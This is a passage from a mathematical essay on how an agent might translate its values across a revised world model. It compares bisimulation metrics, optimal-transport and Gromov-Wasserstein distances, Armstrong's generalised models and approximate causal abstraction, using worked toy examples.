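The proof works because $V^*$ follows the same form of recursion as the distance: the value of a state is the largest achievable sum of the immediate reward and the discounted expected value of the next state. If the values of any two next states differ by no more than their distance, the expected values differ by no more than the average distance that probability is shipped. So if the bound holds in one round, it holds in the next.

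Ferns and colleagues also tried a formula that replaces the Wasserstein distance with total variation and counts any two states that are not exactly bisimilar as completely different. On a grid of 25 cells, it was 100 to 10,000 times faster to compute. But it kept some of the brittleness that measuring distance was meant to remove. When they used it to merge states within a given tolerance at a high discount factor, a small increase in the tolerance changed the result from merging no states to merging all of them.

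### Two models with different states

A new world model is a second process with states of its own. Earlier researchers compared two processes by treating them as separate parts of one large process, or by simply using the formula across both without proving that the result behaved like a distance. Tao, Xu and You (2025), in *A Generalized Bisimulation Metric of State Similarity between Markov Decision Processes*, supply the proofs. For a state $s$ of model 1 and a state $s'$ of model 2, they define

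$$d(s,s') = \max_a \Big( |R_1(s,a) - R_2(s',a)| + \gamma\, W_d\big(P_1(\cdot \mid s,a),\, P_2(\cdot \mid s',a)\big) \Big).$$

The shipment now runs from the states of one model to those of the other, so the models need not have the same number of states. They do need the same actions and the same discount factor. The definition is symmetric, and it satisfies the triangle inequality across three models: for any state $s''$ of a third model, $d(s,s') \le d(s,s'') + d(s'',s')$. This is the property that de Blanc's argument from a common reality needs and his own score does not guarantee. The bound on values also carries over:

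$$|V_1^*(s) - V_2^*(s')| \le d(s,s').$$

Tao and colleagues also prove a bound on how much an agent loses by keeping its old policy in a new model. Suppose the agent keeps the policy that was optimal in the old model and acts in each new state $s'$ as it would have acted in an old state $f(s')$, where $f$ maps new states to old ones, as de Blanc's map does. Compared with acting optimally in the new model, the agent loses at most $\frac{2}{1-\gamma}$ times the largest distance between any $s'$ and its partner $f(s')$. In their tests on random processes with 20 states and five actions, this bound always held, while an earlier measure of similarity between models failed to bound the loss. But the factor is 20 for $\gamma = 0.9$ and 200 for $\gamma = 0.99$, so the bound is loose and is informative only when the partners are very close.

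### How the discount factor decides what is close

Suppose that in model 1 a machine gives a reward of 1 at every step forever. In model 2 it also gives a reward of 1 per step, but it breaks down permanently with probability 0.01 per step and then gives no reward. There is only one action.

Let $D$ be the distance between the working machine of model 1 and the broken machine of model 2. Their rewards differ by 1 now and at every later step, so $D = 1 + \gamma D$, which gives $D = 1/(1-\gamma)$. This is the largest distance possible with rewards between 0 and 1. Let $d$ be the distance between the two working machines. Their current rewards agree. At the next step, the machine of model 1 has a working partner with probability 0.99 and a broken one with probability 0.01, so

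$$d = \gamma\,(0.99\, d + 0.01\, D), \qquad \text{and hence} \qquad d = \frac{0.01\,\gamma D}{1 - 0.99\,\gamma}.$$

For $\gamma = 0.9$, the distance is about 0.83 out of a maximum of 10. For $\gamma = 0.99$, it is about 49.7 out of 100. The bound on values is exact in this example. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the reliable machine is worth 10 and the fragile one 9.17, a difference of about 0.83, which equals the distance.

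The same revision is thus small for an impatient agent and large for a patient one. The distance is about half its maximum when $1/(1-\gamma)$, roughly how far ahead the agent looks, equals the expected time to a breakdown, here 100 steps. With $\gamma = 0.999$, it is 91% of the maximum. Two agents with the same evidence can therefore disagree about how much they have changed their minds. This seems right if $\gamma$ expresses how much each agent cares about the future. It is harder to defend if $\gamma$ is only a device to keep sums finite, because the continuity requirement then depends on a number chosen for mathematical convenience.

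For a fixed $\gamma$, though, the distance shrinks smoothly with the chance of a breakdown. Tao and colleagues prove a bound for two models that share their states and rewards. The distance between the two versions of any state is at most $\gamma \bar R/(1-\gamma)^2$ times the largest total variation between the models' transition probabilities, where $\bar R$ is the largest difference between any two rewards for the same action. This applies to the machines if model 1 also includes a broken machine that the working one never turns into. The bound is 0.9 for $\gamma = 0.9$, close to the true 0.83, and 99 for $\gamma = 0.99$, about twice the true distance.

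Ferns and colleagues remark that a distance between states can be extended to a distance between whole models. One way is to compare the states the agent currently takes itself to be in, which gives 0.83 for two working machines. Another is to take the largest distance from any state in either model to its nearest counterpart in the other. Without the added state, model 1 contains nothing like a broken machine, so this distance is 10 even if the chance of a breakdown is one in a billion. Comparing current states seems better suited to continuity, since a revision that adds a remote possibility should be able to count as small. But this comparison gives little weight to states the agent is unlikely to reach soon, so it hardly restricts how a translation values them.

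### Matching without a discount

Computer scientists who verify systems often want to know whether something will ever happen, so they use a distance that does not discount later differences. *Robust Probabilistic Bisimilarity for Labelled Markov Chains* (Fatmi, Kiefer and colleagues, 2025) studies this distance for models without actions. States with different labels are at distance 1. For two states with the same label, the distance is the smallest probability that the two runs starting from them ever show different labels, over all ways of running them side by side.

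This distance can jump when a probability changes only slightly. In one of their examples, one coin always shows heads, and a second coin switches to tails with probability $\varepsilon$ at each step and then stays there. The distance between them is 0 when $\varepsilon = 0$ but 1 for every positive $\varepsilon$, because the second coin is then certain to show tails eventually. Apart from the labels, this is the example of the two machines with $\gamma = 1$. Repeated tosses of a fair coin and of a slightly biased one are also at distance 1, as they are under total variation over the infinite future.

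*On the Continuity of the Probabilistic Bisimilarity Distance* (Fatmi, Kiefer and colleagues, 2026), by the same group, gives the exact condition for avoiding such jumps. The distance $\delta$ between two states of a model is continuous in the transition probabilities if and only if the states can be run side by side in some suitable way so that they reach the same state with probability $1 - \delta$. It isn't enough for them to behave alike forever in separate states, because a tiny perturbation at every step can eventually make their behaviour differ.

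The condition often fails. In the standard test models for which Fatmi and colleagues report any discontinuity, the distance is continuous for between 8% and 95% of the pairs of states, depending on the model. In an example from their earlier paper, merging all bisimilar states shrinks a model from 111,294 states to 81, but merging only those that stay close under perturbation leaves 38,770.

Two separate world models have no states in common, so a state in one and its partner in the other can never reach the same state. By the condition, the undiscounted distance between the models is therefore discontinuous wherever it is less than 1. The theorem allows perturbations that add new transitions; the group has not yet studied perturbations that only adjust existing ones. Under this distance, arbitrarily small corrections to a model can count as large revisions, which a continuity requirement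 does not constrain. An agent that cares about permanent outcomes thus faces the same difficulty here as with predictive distances.

### Matching as optimal transport

Calo, Jonsson and colleagues (2024), in *Bisimulation Metrics are Optimal Transport Distances, and Can be Computed Efficiently*, show that for models without actions, a discounted bisimulation distance is a transport distance between whole histories instead of next states. Pairing state $x$ with state $y$ has a ground cost $c(x,y)$, and running the two models side by side gives a discounted sum of these costs. If $c(x,y)$ is the difference in rewards, the smallest expected sum equals the bisimulation distance up to a constant factor. *Differentiating Bisimulation Metrics* (2026) uses the names of the bisimulation and transport distances interchangeably.

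When the two models are run side by side, the next pair of states may depend on what has happened in both models, but not on what either will do later. In the hidden coin example, let the ground cost be 1 when the observations differ and 0 otherwise, with $\gamma = 0.9$. If the pairing could depend on later outcomes, every run that ends in heads could be paired with another that ends in heads, and the cost would be zero. Because it can't, a coin that has landed must be paired at step 1 with one that hasn't. Half the time, the observations then differ from step 2 onwards, which costs 10 when discounted to step 2. Discounting over the first two steps gives a distance of $0.81 \times 0.5 \times 10$, or about 4 out of 10, although the predictive distance is zero.

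Matching is therefore a finer measure than prediction, so the continuity requirement is weaker. An agent that changes its mind about when the coin landed has made a large revision by this measure, so its values may change a great deal without violating continuity. This is reasonable if the agent cares whether hidden events have already happened, but too permissive if it only cares how the coin lands.

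Calo and colleagues allow any ground cost, including one based on rewards. In *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning*, a 2026 survey, Zhu, Hepburn and colleagues use the ground cost to encode what makes two states close. In a navigation task, for example, it could be the length of the route between two places. They list a badly specified cost as one reason a method can fail. The choice of cost is especially delicate when translating values, as de Blanc's procedure and the problem of reward labels both show.

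### De Blanc's approximate bisimulation

De Blanc's procedure can be seen as a search for an approximate bisimulation with sensor readings as labels. It searches directly for the best matching between states instead of computing distances between them. Besides $\varphi$, it uses a second stochastic map from old states to new ones. He writes this map as $\varphi^{-1}$, although it need not be a true inverse.

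If the matching is good, the agent can predict the effect of an action in the new model by a detour through the old one. It translates the new state with $\varphi$, applies the old transition matrix, and translates the result back with $\varphi^{-1}$. The composite $\varphi^{-1} T_0^x \varphi$ should therefore be close to $T_1^x$ for every action $x$. The sensors need only half of the detour, since both models share the sensor symbols, so $A_0 \varphi$ should be close to $A_1$. Together with the same conditions in the other direction, this gives the score

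$$\sum_x D(T_1^x \,\|\, \varphi^{-1} T_0^x \varphi) + D(A_1 \,\|\, A_0 \varphi) + \sum_x D(T_0^x \,\|\, \varphi\, T_1^x \varphi^{-1}) + D(A_0 \,\|\, A_1 \varphi^{-1}),$$

where $D$ adds up the Kullback-Leibler divergences of the columns. De Blanc describes the sensor terms this way in his text, but his printed formula has an extra factor in each of them, with $\varphi^{-1} A_0 \varphi$ in place of $A_0 \varphi$. That cannot be right in general. In the corridor example, $A_0 \varphi$ has three rows, one for each sensor symbol, while $\varphi^{-1}$ has four columns, one for each old cell, so the product does not exist.

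De Blanc minimised the score for the corridor by hill climbing, which means starting from random maps and making small changes that improve the score. The program found several local optima, maps that no small change improves. The best result of ten runs was the following matrix $\varphi$, in which each column gives the probabilities that a new cell corresponds to each of the old ones:

| | New cell 1 | New cell 2 | New cell 3 | New cell 4 | New cell 5 |
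| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Old cell 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Old cell 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.503 | 0 | 0 |
| Old cell 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.496 | 1 | 0 |
| Old cell 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The old ends correspond to the new ends, the two old inner cells correspond to the new cells next to the ends, and the new middle cell is divided about equally between the two old inner cells. The agent's goal was to stand at the right end, with utility 1 there and 0 elsewhere. The translated utilities are the same, which de Blanc considers the most plausible answer.

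The map back is less tidy, sending the second old cell to the second new cell with probability 0.715, to the middle one with 0.270 and to the first with 0.014. Some spreading is needed to keep the divergence finite. In the new model, an agent in the fourth cell that moves left arrives in the middle cell. Through the old model, the same agent maps to the third old cell, moves left to the second, and maps back to the middle new cell with probability 0.270. If that probability were zero, the path through the old model would assign zero probability to an outcome that is certain in the new one, and the divergence would be infinite. Even so, de Blanc notes that a round trip through both maps nearly recovers the starting state.

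The goal in this example is easy to translate because the right end has its own sensor reading. Suppose instead that the agent valued only the third old cell. The same $\varphi$ would give the fourth new cell a utility of 1 and the middle cell 0.496. The third old cell was both third from the left and second from the right, but in the new model these are different cells. The structure of the two models cannot show which one the agent wanted, so the matching gives utility to both.

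Under a discounted bisimulation distance, the nearest old cell to each new cell is also the one that $\varphi$ picks. Let the ground distance be 1 when the sensor readings differ, take the worst action at each step, and let $\gamma = 0.9$. The two right ends are 3.8 apart, out of a maximum of 10, and the new corridor's middle cell is 4.7 from both inner cells of the old one. These distances are large because an agent can walk to a spot where the models' sensor readings differ and step back and forth there. In corridors of 100 and 101 cells, the agent would take much longer to reach such a spot, and every new cell is within about 0.03 of some old one.

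The distance has two practical advantages over de Blanc's score. Repeating the recursion always leads to the same solution, so there are no local optima, and transport costs stay finite when one model allows a reading that the other excludes. The score has the advantage of weighing all states together and producing a single stochastic map. This map gives the middle cell an average, while a rule that picks the nearest old state has to break the tie.

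### The circularity of reward labels

The distances of Ferns and Tao require rewards in both models. This requirement is reasonable when an engineer wants to move a policy from a simulator to the real world, because both reward functions are known. But in the translation problem, the new model's reward function is missing.

If the distance is computed from old rewards that have already been translated, it depends on the translation it is supposed to test. The first term of $d(s,s')$ is $|R_1(s,a) - R_2(s',a)|$, so the new reward can never differ from the old one by more than the distance, whatever the translation. A bad translation that rewards cold instead of warmth would increase the measured distance between the two models, and the bound would still hold.

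Choosing the new rewards to minimize the distance is even worse. In the example of the machines, giving the broken machine a reward of 1 at every step brings the distance to zero. The old model contains only a machine that gives rewards forever, so the closest new model is one in which a breakdown doesn't reduce the reward, and the agent would stop caring whether the machine works.

Using observations as labels removes the circularity, because both models share the sensor symbols, which therefore need no translation. Fatmi and colleagues use observations as labels, and Calo and colleagues' ground cost allows it. For noisy sensors, a natural ground cost is the total variation between the distributions of readings in the two states. Tao and colleagues' proof of the triangle inequality still works with this cost, because total variation also satisfies that inequality.

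But the direct bound on values now holds only for values that depend on the labels. If the reward is a function of the current sensor reading and lies between 0 and 1, its expected difference between two states is at most their total variation, so the earlier argument still applies. Fatmi and colleagues cite the more general result that the undiscounted distance equals the largest difference between the two states in any property that a certain logic can express in terms of labels, such as the probability of ever reaching tails. Neither result covers a utility function on hidden states.

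A weaker bound is still available for such functions. Let $L$ be the largest ratio $|U(s) - U(t)| / d(s,t)$ between any two old states, where $d$ now uses observations as labels, and give each new state $s'$ the utility of its nearest old state $f(s')$. By the triangle inequality, for every old state $s$,

$$|U(f(s')) - U(s)| \le L\, d(f(s'), s) \le L\,\big(d(f(s'), s') + d(s', s)\big) \le 2L\, d(s, s').$$

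So if a new state is close to several old ones, it hardly matters which of them provides its utility. The same reasoning gives a bound on differences in optimal value if the distance discounts the future less steeply than the agent does. If the agent's discount factor is $\gamma$ and the distance uses a larger factor $\gamma'$, optimal values differ by at most $2L/(1 - \gamma/\gamma')$ times the distance. For $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\gamma' = 0.99$, the bound is $22L$ times the distance.

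How useful this bound is depends on $L$. For the goal of standing at the right end, $L$ is 0.19 in the four-cell corridor. With $\gamma' = 0.9$, the bound on the difference in utility between the two right ends is about 1.5, which is useless for utilities between 0 and 1. For corridors of 100 and 101 cells, the bound is less than 0.0001. If the agent distinguishes between two bisimilar states, $L$ is infinite and there is no bound. This happens with the coin in the sealed box, and it may happen with the diamond maximiser. If every state of the simulated world corresponds to a state of the computer that simulates it, real and simulated diamonds are bisimilar with respect to the webcam's output.

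Observation labels also make the distance sensitive to changes that have nothing to do with the agent's values. In the heater example, the thermometer turns out to show each reading half the time in a warm room. The rooms warm and cool as before, so with warmth as the reward, the distance between the old and new warm rooms is zero. With readings as labels and $\gamma = 0.9$, the distance is 3 out of a possible 10, because the agent could keep heating and the distributions of readings would differ by 0.3 at every step. A continuity requirement based on this distance would allow a noticeable change of values after a correction to the thermometer alone.

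### When the actions differ

All the distances so far compare the same action in both states. An agent with new motors has no shared set of actions to compare, and even with its old motors, different actions may now have the same effect. *Bounding Performance Loss in Approximate MDP Homomorphisms* (Taylor, Precup and Panangaden, 2008) gives the example of a cross-shaped world with a reward at the centre. Moving south from the northern arm has the same effect as moving north from the southern arm, but no two cells are bisimilar, because bisimulation only compares moving north in one cell with moving north in the other.

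Their lax bisimulation drops this restriction. Two states are equivalent if every action in one has some counterpart in the other with the same reward and the same probabilities of moving into each group. The corresponding distance first compares single actions,

$$\delta\big((s,a),(s',b)\big) = c_R\,|r(s,a) - r(s',b)| + c_T\, W_d\big(P(\cdot \mid s,a),\, P(\cdot \mid s',b)\big),$$

and then lets each action find its best counterpart:

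$$d(s,s') = \max\Big( \max_a \min_b \delta,\; \max_b \min_a \delta \Big).$$

The distance is thus the mismatch of whichever action, in either state, is hardest to match. It is never larger than the ordinary bisimulation distance and still bounds differences in optimal value. According to *Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion* (2026), the two differ in purpose, because ordinary bisimulation distances use actions only to test states, whereas the lax distance also matches the actions. In the cross-shaped world, matching actions lets Taylor and colleagues reduce the 25 cells to six or seven groups, close to one for the centre and one for each distance from it.

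Tao and colleagues extend the lax distance to two processes with different sets of actions, and find that symmetry, the triangle inequality and the bound on optimal values still hold. This covers the case of new motors, which de Blanc left open. New sensors remain a problem, because observation labels must mean the same thing in both models.

Allowing any action to match any other also makes the distance coarser. Suppose an agent in the cross-shaped world prefers the northern arm, and its sensors show only how far it is from the centre. Ordinary bisimulation distinguishes the northern arm from the southern one, because moving south leads towards the centre in the first and away from it in the second. The lax distance between corresponding cells in the two arms is zero, so no continuous translation can preserve the preference. Taylor and colleagues allow prior knowledge to restrict which actions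 can be matched, so a designer who knew about this preference could forbid matching north with south.

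## Distance measured by variables and structure

Bisimulation treats a state as a single point with a label. Models usually consist of several variables, such as pressure, volume and temperature, and a revision may keep some of them, split others and add new ones. A distance that accounts for these parts could register changes that don't affect the predictions. It also needs a way to determine which parts of the two models correspond.

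### Armstrong's generalised models

Armstrong's *Generalised models*, a sequence of posts mostly from 2021, represents a world model by a set of features $F$ and a probability distribution $Q$. A feature is a quantity with a set of possible values, and a possible world gives every feature a value. In Armstrong's example of a gas, the features are pressure $P$, volume $V$ and temperature $T$. Pressure and volume take whole-number values from 1 to 4, and $Q$ gives a probability of 1/16 to each of the 16 worlds in which $T = PV$. The model contains the gas law only implicitly, by giving probability zero to every world that breaks it.

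Armstrong compares two models using a relation $r$, a set of pairs $(w_0, w_1)$ in which the old world $w_0$ and the new world $w_1$ could describe the same situation. For example, $r$ could pair a temperature in the gas model with every arrangement of atoms that has the corresponding average energy. The models fit perfectly along $r$ if some joint distribution over the pairs in $r$ has marginals $Q_0$ and $Q_1$. Both models are then partial descriptions of one underlying model. Such a distribution exists exactly when no set of worlds in either model is more probable than the set of all worlds paired with its members in the other.

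Usually the fit is imperfect. The length of $r$ is the least change to the two distributions that would make it perfect:

$$L(r) = \min_{Q_0', Q_1'} \big( \|Q_0 - Q_0'\|_1 + \|Q_1 - Q_1'\|_1 \big),$$

where the minimum runs over all pairs of distributions that fit along $r$, and $\|\cdot\|_1$ adds up the absolute differences over all worlds.

Suppose the heater agent's old model gives cold and warm a probability of 0.5 each. The new model adds a middle state that can be a partner to either. If the new probabilities of cold, middle and warm are 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4, half of the middle state's probability can be matched with the old cold state and half with the old warm state, so the length is zero. If the new probabilities are instead 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, the old warm state's partners have a total probability of only 0.4. This leaves a probability of 0.1 unmatched in each model, so the length is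 0.2.

The length is zero exactly when the fit is perfect, and reversing the relation doesn't change it. It also obeys a form of the triangle inequality. Let $r$ relate model 0 to model 1, let $p$ relate model 1 to model 2, and let $pr$ pair the worlds of models 0 and 2 that have a partner in common. If every world with positive probability has such a partner in the neighbouring model, in both directions, then

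$$L(pr) \le L(r) + L(p).$$

The proof uses the fact that one can always make two distributions fit each other by changing only one of them. One keeps $Q_1$ fixed and adjusts $Q_0$ and $Q_2$ to fit it, with changes of size $L(r)$ and $L(p)$. The adjusted distributions then also fit each other along $pr$. More generally, Armstrong shows that one can divide the change between two models in any proportion. Changing only one model amounts to treating it as the approximation and the other as correct.

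### Measuring the severity of a crisis

Armstrong proposes the length $L(r)$ as a measure of how severe an ontological crisis is. Newtonian mechanics and relativity make nearly the same predictions for slow objects but very different ones for fast objects. Suppose the two models agree about everything slow and both give fast particles a probability of one in a million. Then the length is at most two in a million, however much they disagree about those particles. A small length can therefore mean either that the models agree or that they disagree only about rare situations. As with Lorxus's weighting by what exists, the agent's own actions can change the result. If it builds a particle accelerator, the same two theories may be far apart.

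Armstrong lists "a completely different way of seeing the world" as the first element of an ontological crisis, and admits that $L$ does not measure it. If a theory of particles and a theory of fields fit along $r$, their length is zero, even if they have no feature in common. Armstrong suggests that $L$ could be supplemented with a measure of how strongly a model's features depend on one another, calculated by adding up the entropies of the single features and subtracting the entropy of the whole distribution. In the gas model this gives $2 + 2 + 3.08 - 4 = 3.08$ bits. Adding a second feature that repeats the temperature under another name doubles the figure to 6.16 bits. Because the measure is so sensitive to redundant features, it can't yet be used to determine how different two ways of seeing the world are.

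### Which relations to allow

A continuity requirement needs a distance between models. The smallest length $L(r)$ over all relations $r$ can't serve as this distance because it is always zero, even between a model of the weather and a model of a card game. If $r$ pairs every old world with every new one, any two distributions that each sum to 1 fit perfectly, since the two worlds can be drawn independently.

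So one has to restrict the relations. If the permitted class contains the relation that pairs each world with itself, and reversing or combining permitted relations gives permitted ones, then by the properties above the smallest length within the class is a pseudometric. A useful class can't contain every merger of worlds. If it did, any two models would be at distance zero by the triangle inequality, because merging all the worlds of one model into a single world has length zero, and so does splitting that world into the worlds of the other. Which mergers are harmless depends on what the agent values.

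One natural restriction is to pair two worlds only if they contain the same sensor readings. The largest relation of this kind has a length of exactly twice the total variation distance between the models' predictions for those readings, so the length depends on the models' structure only through these predictions. To compare more than predictions, $r$ has to specify which hidden features correspond, which is a large part of what the agent was trying to find out.

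A category theorist (a mathematician who studies structures through the maps between them) examined Armstrong's framework and concluded that nobody has yet identified the right class of relations. One objection is that a relation either holds between two worlds or doesn't, while $Q$ uses probabilities. Another concerns the most ordinary revision, learning that something has happened. An observation eliminates the worlds that contradict it, and these worlds have no partners in the new model, so the relation fails every condition that Armstrong considers for a good fit. Its length is also misleading. If an agent observes an event to which it gave a probability of 0.01, it eliminates worlds with a total probability of 0.99, so the length is 0.99 even before the agent rescales the remaining probabilities, though its picture of how the world works may not have changed at all.

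The critic suggests replacing relations with a joint distribution over the features of both models. This handles degrees of compatibility, but any two models have many joint distributions, so the approach needs a way to select one.

### Comparing distances inside each model

The Wasserstein distance selects a joint distribution by the cost of moving probability, which requires a distance between the states of one model and the states of the other. The Gromov-Wasserstein distance requires only distances within each model. Let $d_X$ and $d_Y$ be the distances between states inside the two models. In its simplest version, as *Optimal Transport for Machine Learners* sets it out, the distance is

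$$GW = \min_\pi \sum_{x, x', y, y'} \big| d_X(x, x') - d_Y(y, y') \big| \, \pi(x, y)\, \pi(x', y'),$$

where $\pi$ runs over the joint distributions that give each state its own model's probability. One can read the sum as an experiment. Draw two matched pairs, $(x, y)$ and $(x', y')$, and check whether $x$ is as far from $x'$ as $y$ is from $y'$. The formula never compares $x$ with $y$ directly. The two sets of states can therefore have different dimensions, coordinates and features, as *Structure-Preserving Multi-View Embedding Using Gromov-Wasserstein Optimal Transport* (2026) points out.

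The distance obeys the triangle inequality and is zero exactly when one can pair the states one to one so that all internal distances and probabilities agree. Unlike the smallest $L(r)$, it doesn't collapse to zero when minimised over all matchings, because it counts differences between the two models' internal distances.

The result depends, however, on how one measures those internal distances. Suppose one model describes a lamp with three equally probable brightness settings, 1, 2 and 4, and another has three equally probable states at 0, 1 and 2. On a base-2 logarithmic scale, the lamp's settings become 0, 1 and 2, so the distance between the models is zero. On a linear scale, the lamp's internal distances are 1, 2 and 3, while the other model's are 1, 1 and 2. Under the best matching, two of the three distances differ by 1. Four of the nine possible pairs of draws then have an error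 of 1, so the distance between the models is 4/9 (about 0.44). The two results differ only because the lamp's brightness is recorded on different scales, which is an instance of the general difficulty about representation.

Some internal distances depend less on such choices. One candidate is the bisimulation distance between the states of a single model, with sensor readings as labels. Another is to use transition probabilities in place of distances. *Gromov-Wasserstein Barycenters* (2025) reports that the formula still gives a pseudometric on general networks, in which the numbers between points need not be distances. But splitting a state into identical copies changes the transition probabilities, even though the model behaves the same. For example, a model with one permanent state is bisimilar to a model with two identical states, each of which leads to either of them with probability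 0.5. The formula compares transition probabilities of 1 and 0.5, so it places the two models at distance 0.5. Dividing each transition probability by the probability of the state it leads to reduces the distance to 0 in this case.

A small distance also doesn't guarantee a sensible translation. On the logarithmic scale, two matchings between the lamp and the states 0, 1 and 2 are perfect, one that keeps the order and one that reverses it. An agent that used the reversed matching would turn a preference for bright light into a preference for dim light. *Fused Gromov-Wasserstein distance for structured objects* (Vayer, Chapel and colleagues, 2018) adds a second term for differences in features, such as sensor readings. In its example, two networks of four nodes have the same shape and the same four labels, but the labels are on different nodes. The Wasserstein distance between the labels and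 the Gromov-Wasserstein distance between the shapes are both zero, while the fused distance is positive. Using the fused distance requires deciding how many degrees on a thermometer count as much as one unit of internal distance.

The formula also requires a probability for every state, so it partly measures beliefs about which state the world is in. In another of Vayer and colleagues' examples, both models have two states at distance 1, with probabilities of 1/2 and 1/2 in one model and 1/4 and 3/4 in the other. The Gromov-Wasserstein distance between the models is 0.375. A heater agent that has only become more confident that its room is warm would appear to have a noticeably different model. But small changes in confidence have small effects. *Optimal Transport for Machine Learners* proves that if only the probabilities change, the distance is at most twice the Wasserstein distance between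 the old and new probabilities, which gives a bound of 0.5 here.

The same book describes a sequence of models in which the $n$-th has $n$ equally probable states, each at distance 1 from all the others. The models with $n$ and $m$ states are at most $1/n + 1/m$ apart, so those with 100 and 200 states are at most 0.015 apart. As $n$ grows, the models get closer to one another but don't approach any finite model. An agent that keeps dividing its states in this way needs a uniformly continuous translation, not just a pointwise continuous one, to be sure that its values converge.

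### Comparing the effects of interventions

Causal models describe what happens when someone interferes with a variable, which Armstrong's relation and the internal distances do not. Each variable in a causal model has an equation that computes it from other variables and from outside factors. The outside factors together form the context. An intervention overrides an equation and sets its variable to a chosen value.

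One can compare causal models by their graphs, which have an arrow from each variable to those it directly affects. The structural Hamming distance counts the pairs of variables whose arrows differ. Adding an arrow with a negligible effect therefore counts as a distance of 1, but changing the strength of an existing arrow counts as 0, however large the change. A continuous translation would have to give the same result before and after the change in strength, but its result could change by any amount when the arrow is added.

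Beckers and Halpern (2018), in *Abstracting Causal Models*, compare the effects of interventions instead. They use a detailed model, a coarse model and a map $\tau$ that sends each state of the detailed model to a state of the coarse one. One can predict an intervention's effect in coarse terms either by carrying it out in the detailed model and applying $\tau$ to the result, or by translating the intervention and carrying it out in the coarse model. The coarse model is an exact abstraction if the two predictions always agree. De Blanc's equation for isomorphic models, $\varphi T_1^x = T_0^x \varphi$, requires the same agreement for single steps.

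In one of Beckers and Halpern's examples, a detailed model contains the votes of 99 people, and a coarse model contains only the totals of three groups and the winner. The coarse model keeps everything essential to a campaign manager, but an agent that cares how its neighbour voted cannot express its goal in it. They concede that what counts as an inessential difference is "to some extent in the eye of the beholder".

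Exact agreement is rare in science. The ideal gas law, for instance, is only roughly right about real gases. Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern (2019), in *Approximate Causal Abstraction*, therefore measure the gap between the two routes:

$$d_\tau(M_L, M_H) = \min_{\tau_U} \max_{i,\, u}\; d_H\big( \tau(M_L(u, i)),\; M_H(\tau_U(u), \omega_\tau(i)) \big).$$

Here $M_L(u, i)$ is the state of the detailed model after intervention $i$ in context $u$, $\omega_\tau$ and $\tau_U$ translate interventions and contexts into coarse terms, and $d_H$ is a distance between states of the coarse model. In the main example, the detailed model contains wind speeds and sea temperatures on a grid over the Pacific. The coarse model has one variable for wind and one for temperature, and El Niño is one value of the temperature variable. The error is the largest difference between the temperature category that the coarse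 model predicts and the category that the detailed model's predicted temperatures fall into.

When the new model is the more detailed one, the map $\tau$ can serve as de Blanc's $\varphi$, with $U \circ \tau$ as the translated utility function. If this error is $\alpha$ and $U$ changes by at most $c$ per unit of $d_H$, the two models' values for any intervention differ by at most $c\alpha$. An agent that keeps choosing by its old model therefore loses at most $2c\alpha$.

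When the new model is coarser, a small error guarantees much less. A new model with a single state is an exact abstraction of any model, because it makes no prediction that could be wrong. An agent that adopted it would lose every distinction it had valued, even though the error would be zero.

Errors can also grow over a series of revisions. Beckers and colleagues show that if one first approximates a detailed model with error $\alpha$ and then abstracts exactly, the total error is at most $k\alpha$, where $k$ is the largest factor by which $\tau$ stretches the differences between states. For two successive approximate abstractions with errors $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$, the same reasoning gives a bound of $k\alpha_1 + \alpha_2$, where $k$ belongs to the second map. If every map doubles differences and every revision has an error of 0.01, the bound after ten revisions is 10.23, compared with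 0.1 if no map stretches differences. Maps with thresholds stretch differences a great deal. If temperatures are recorded in hundredths of a degree, and a map labels 20° and above "warm" and everything below "cold", a difference of 0.01 at the threshold becomes a difference of 1.

### Worst cases and averages

The maximum in $d_\tau$ includes interventions that nobody would carry out. Suppose the old model has a single room temperature that determines the thermometer's reading. In the new model, the room has two halves and the thermometer hangs in the left one. Cooling the left half to 10° and heating the right half to 30° counts as setting the room to 20°, but the old model's prediction of the reading is then wrong by 10°. If a fan keeps the halves within 1° of each other, the prediction is never off by more than 0.5°. For such cases, Beckers and colleagues define a version of $d_\tau$ that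 averages the error over the likely ways of carrying out each coarse intervention, then takes the maximum over the coarse interventions.

Later researchers have continued to vary how the error is averaged. *Distributionally Robust Causal Abstractions* (2025) aggregates the error over both interventions and environments, and lets one restrict which environments count. *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery* (2026) learns a coarse model from data and proves that, under regularity conditions, the bound on its abstraction error falls linearly as the learning objective falls. This helps with continuity because better training then reduces the bound proportionately.

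*Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest test so far. It compares more than thirty measures on ten simulated systems, including a gas of interacting particles and an early microprocessor. Each system had a correct coarse explanation and deliberately broken ones. Measures based on observed outputs, sensitivity to inputs or shared information didn't reliably separate the correct explanations from the broken ones. Causal measures did, provided that they also involved disturbing the variables that the coarse model leaves out. If the coarse model is right to omit a variable, disturbing it should change nothing that the model describes. In one experiment, a hidden variable affected the result, and causal abstraction measures without this check consistently failed to detect it.

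Their own measure, the Causal Abstraction Error, passed every test, usually within about 30 sampled interventions. It averages errors because an average is easier to estimate by sampling than a worst case. If a wrong explanation fails on a fraction $p$ of cases, finding the fault takes a number of samples proportional to $1/p$. A fault with an error of 1 that occurs once in a thousand cases raises the average by only 0.001. As with natural latents, a small average limits an agent's losses only if its actions can't make such cases much more common. The benchmark tests only whether a measure separates correct explanations from broken ones, but a Lipschitz bound also needs the size of the error to be meaningful.

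### Maps that fit too well

All these errors are computed for a map $\tau$ chosen in advance. According to *Multi-Level Causal Embeddings* (2026), one common definition of abstraction allows any map that reaches every coarse state and relies on the error measure to rule out bad ones. Méloux and colleagues warn that a sufficiently complicated map can pass even their test. They reduce this risk by requiring each coarse variable to summarise its own separate group of detailed variables. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) calls this constructive form of abstraction perhaps the paradigmatic one.

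Simple maps can also mislead if an agent selects $\tau$ by minimising the error. Suppose that in the heater agent's old model, heating always makes the room warm. The agent then learns that heating works only 80 percent of the time, and that the heater has an indicator light that comes on whenever it runs. A map that takes "warm" from the room's temperature is wrong in 20 percent of cases, while one that takes it from the light is never wrong and is constructive. The map based on the light also passes the check on omitted variables, because disturbing the room's temperature has no effect on the light. The agent would therefore choose this map and end up valuing the light.

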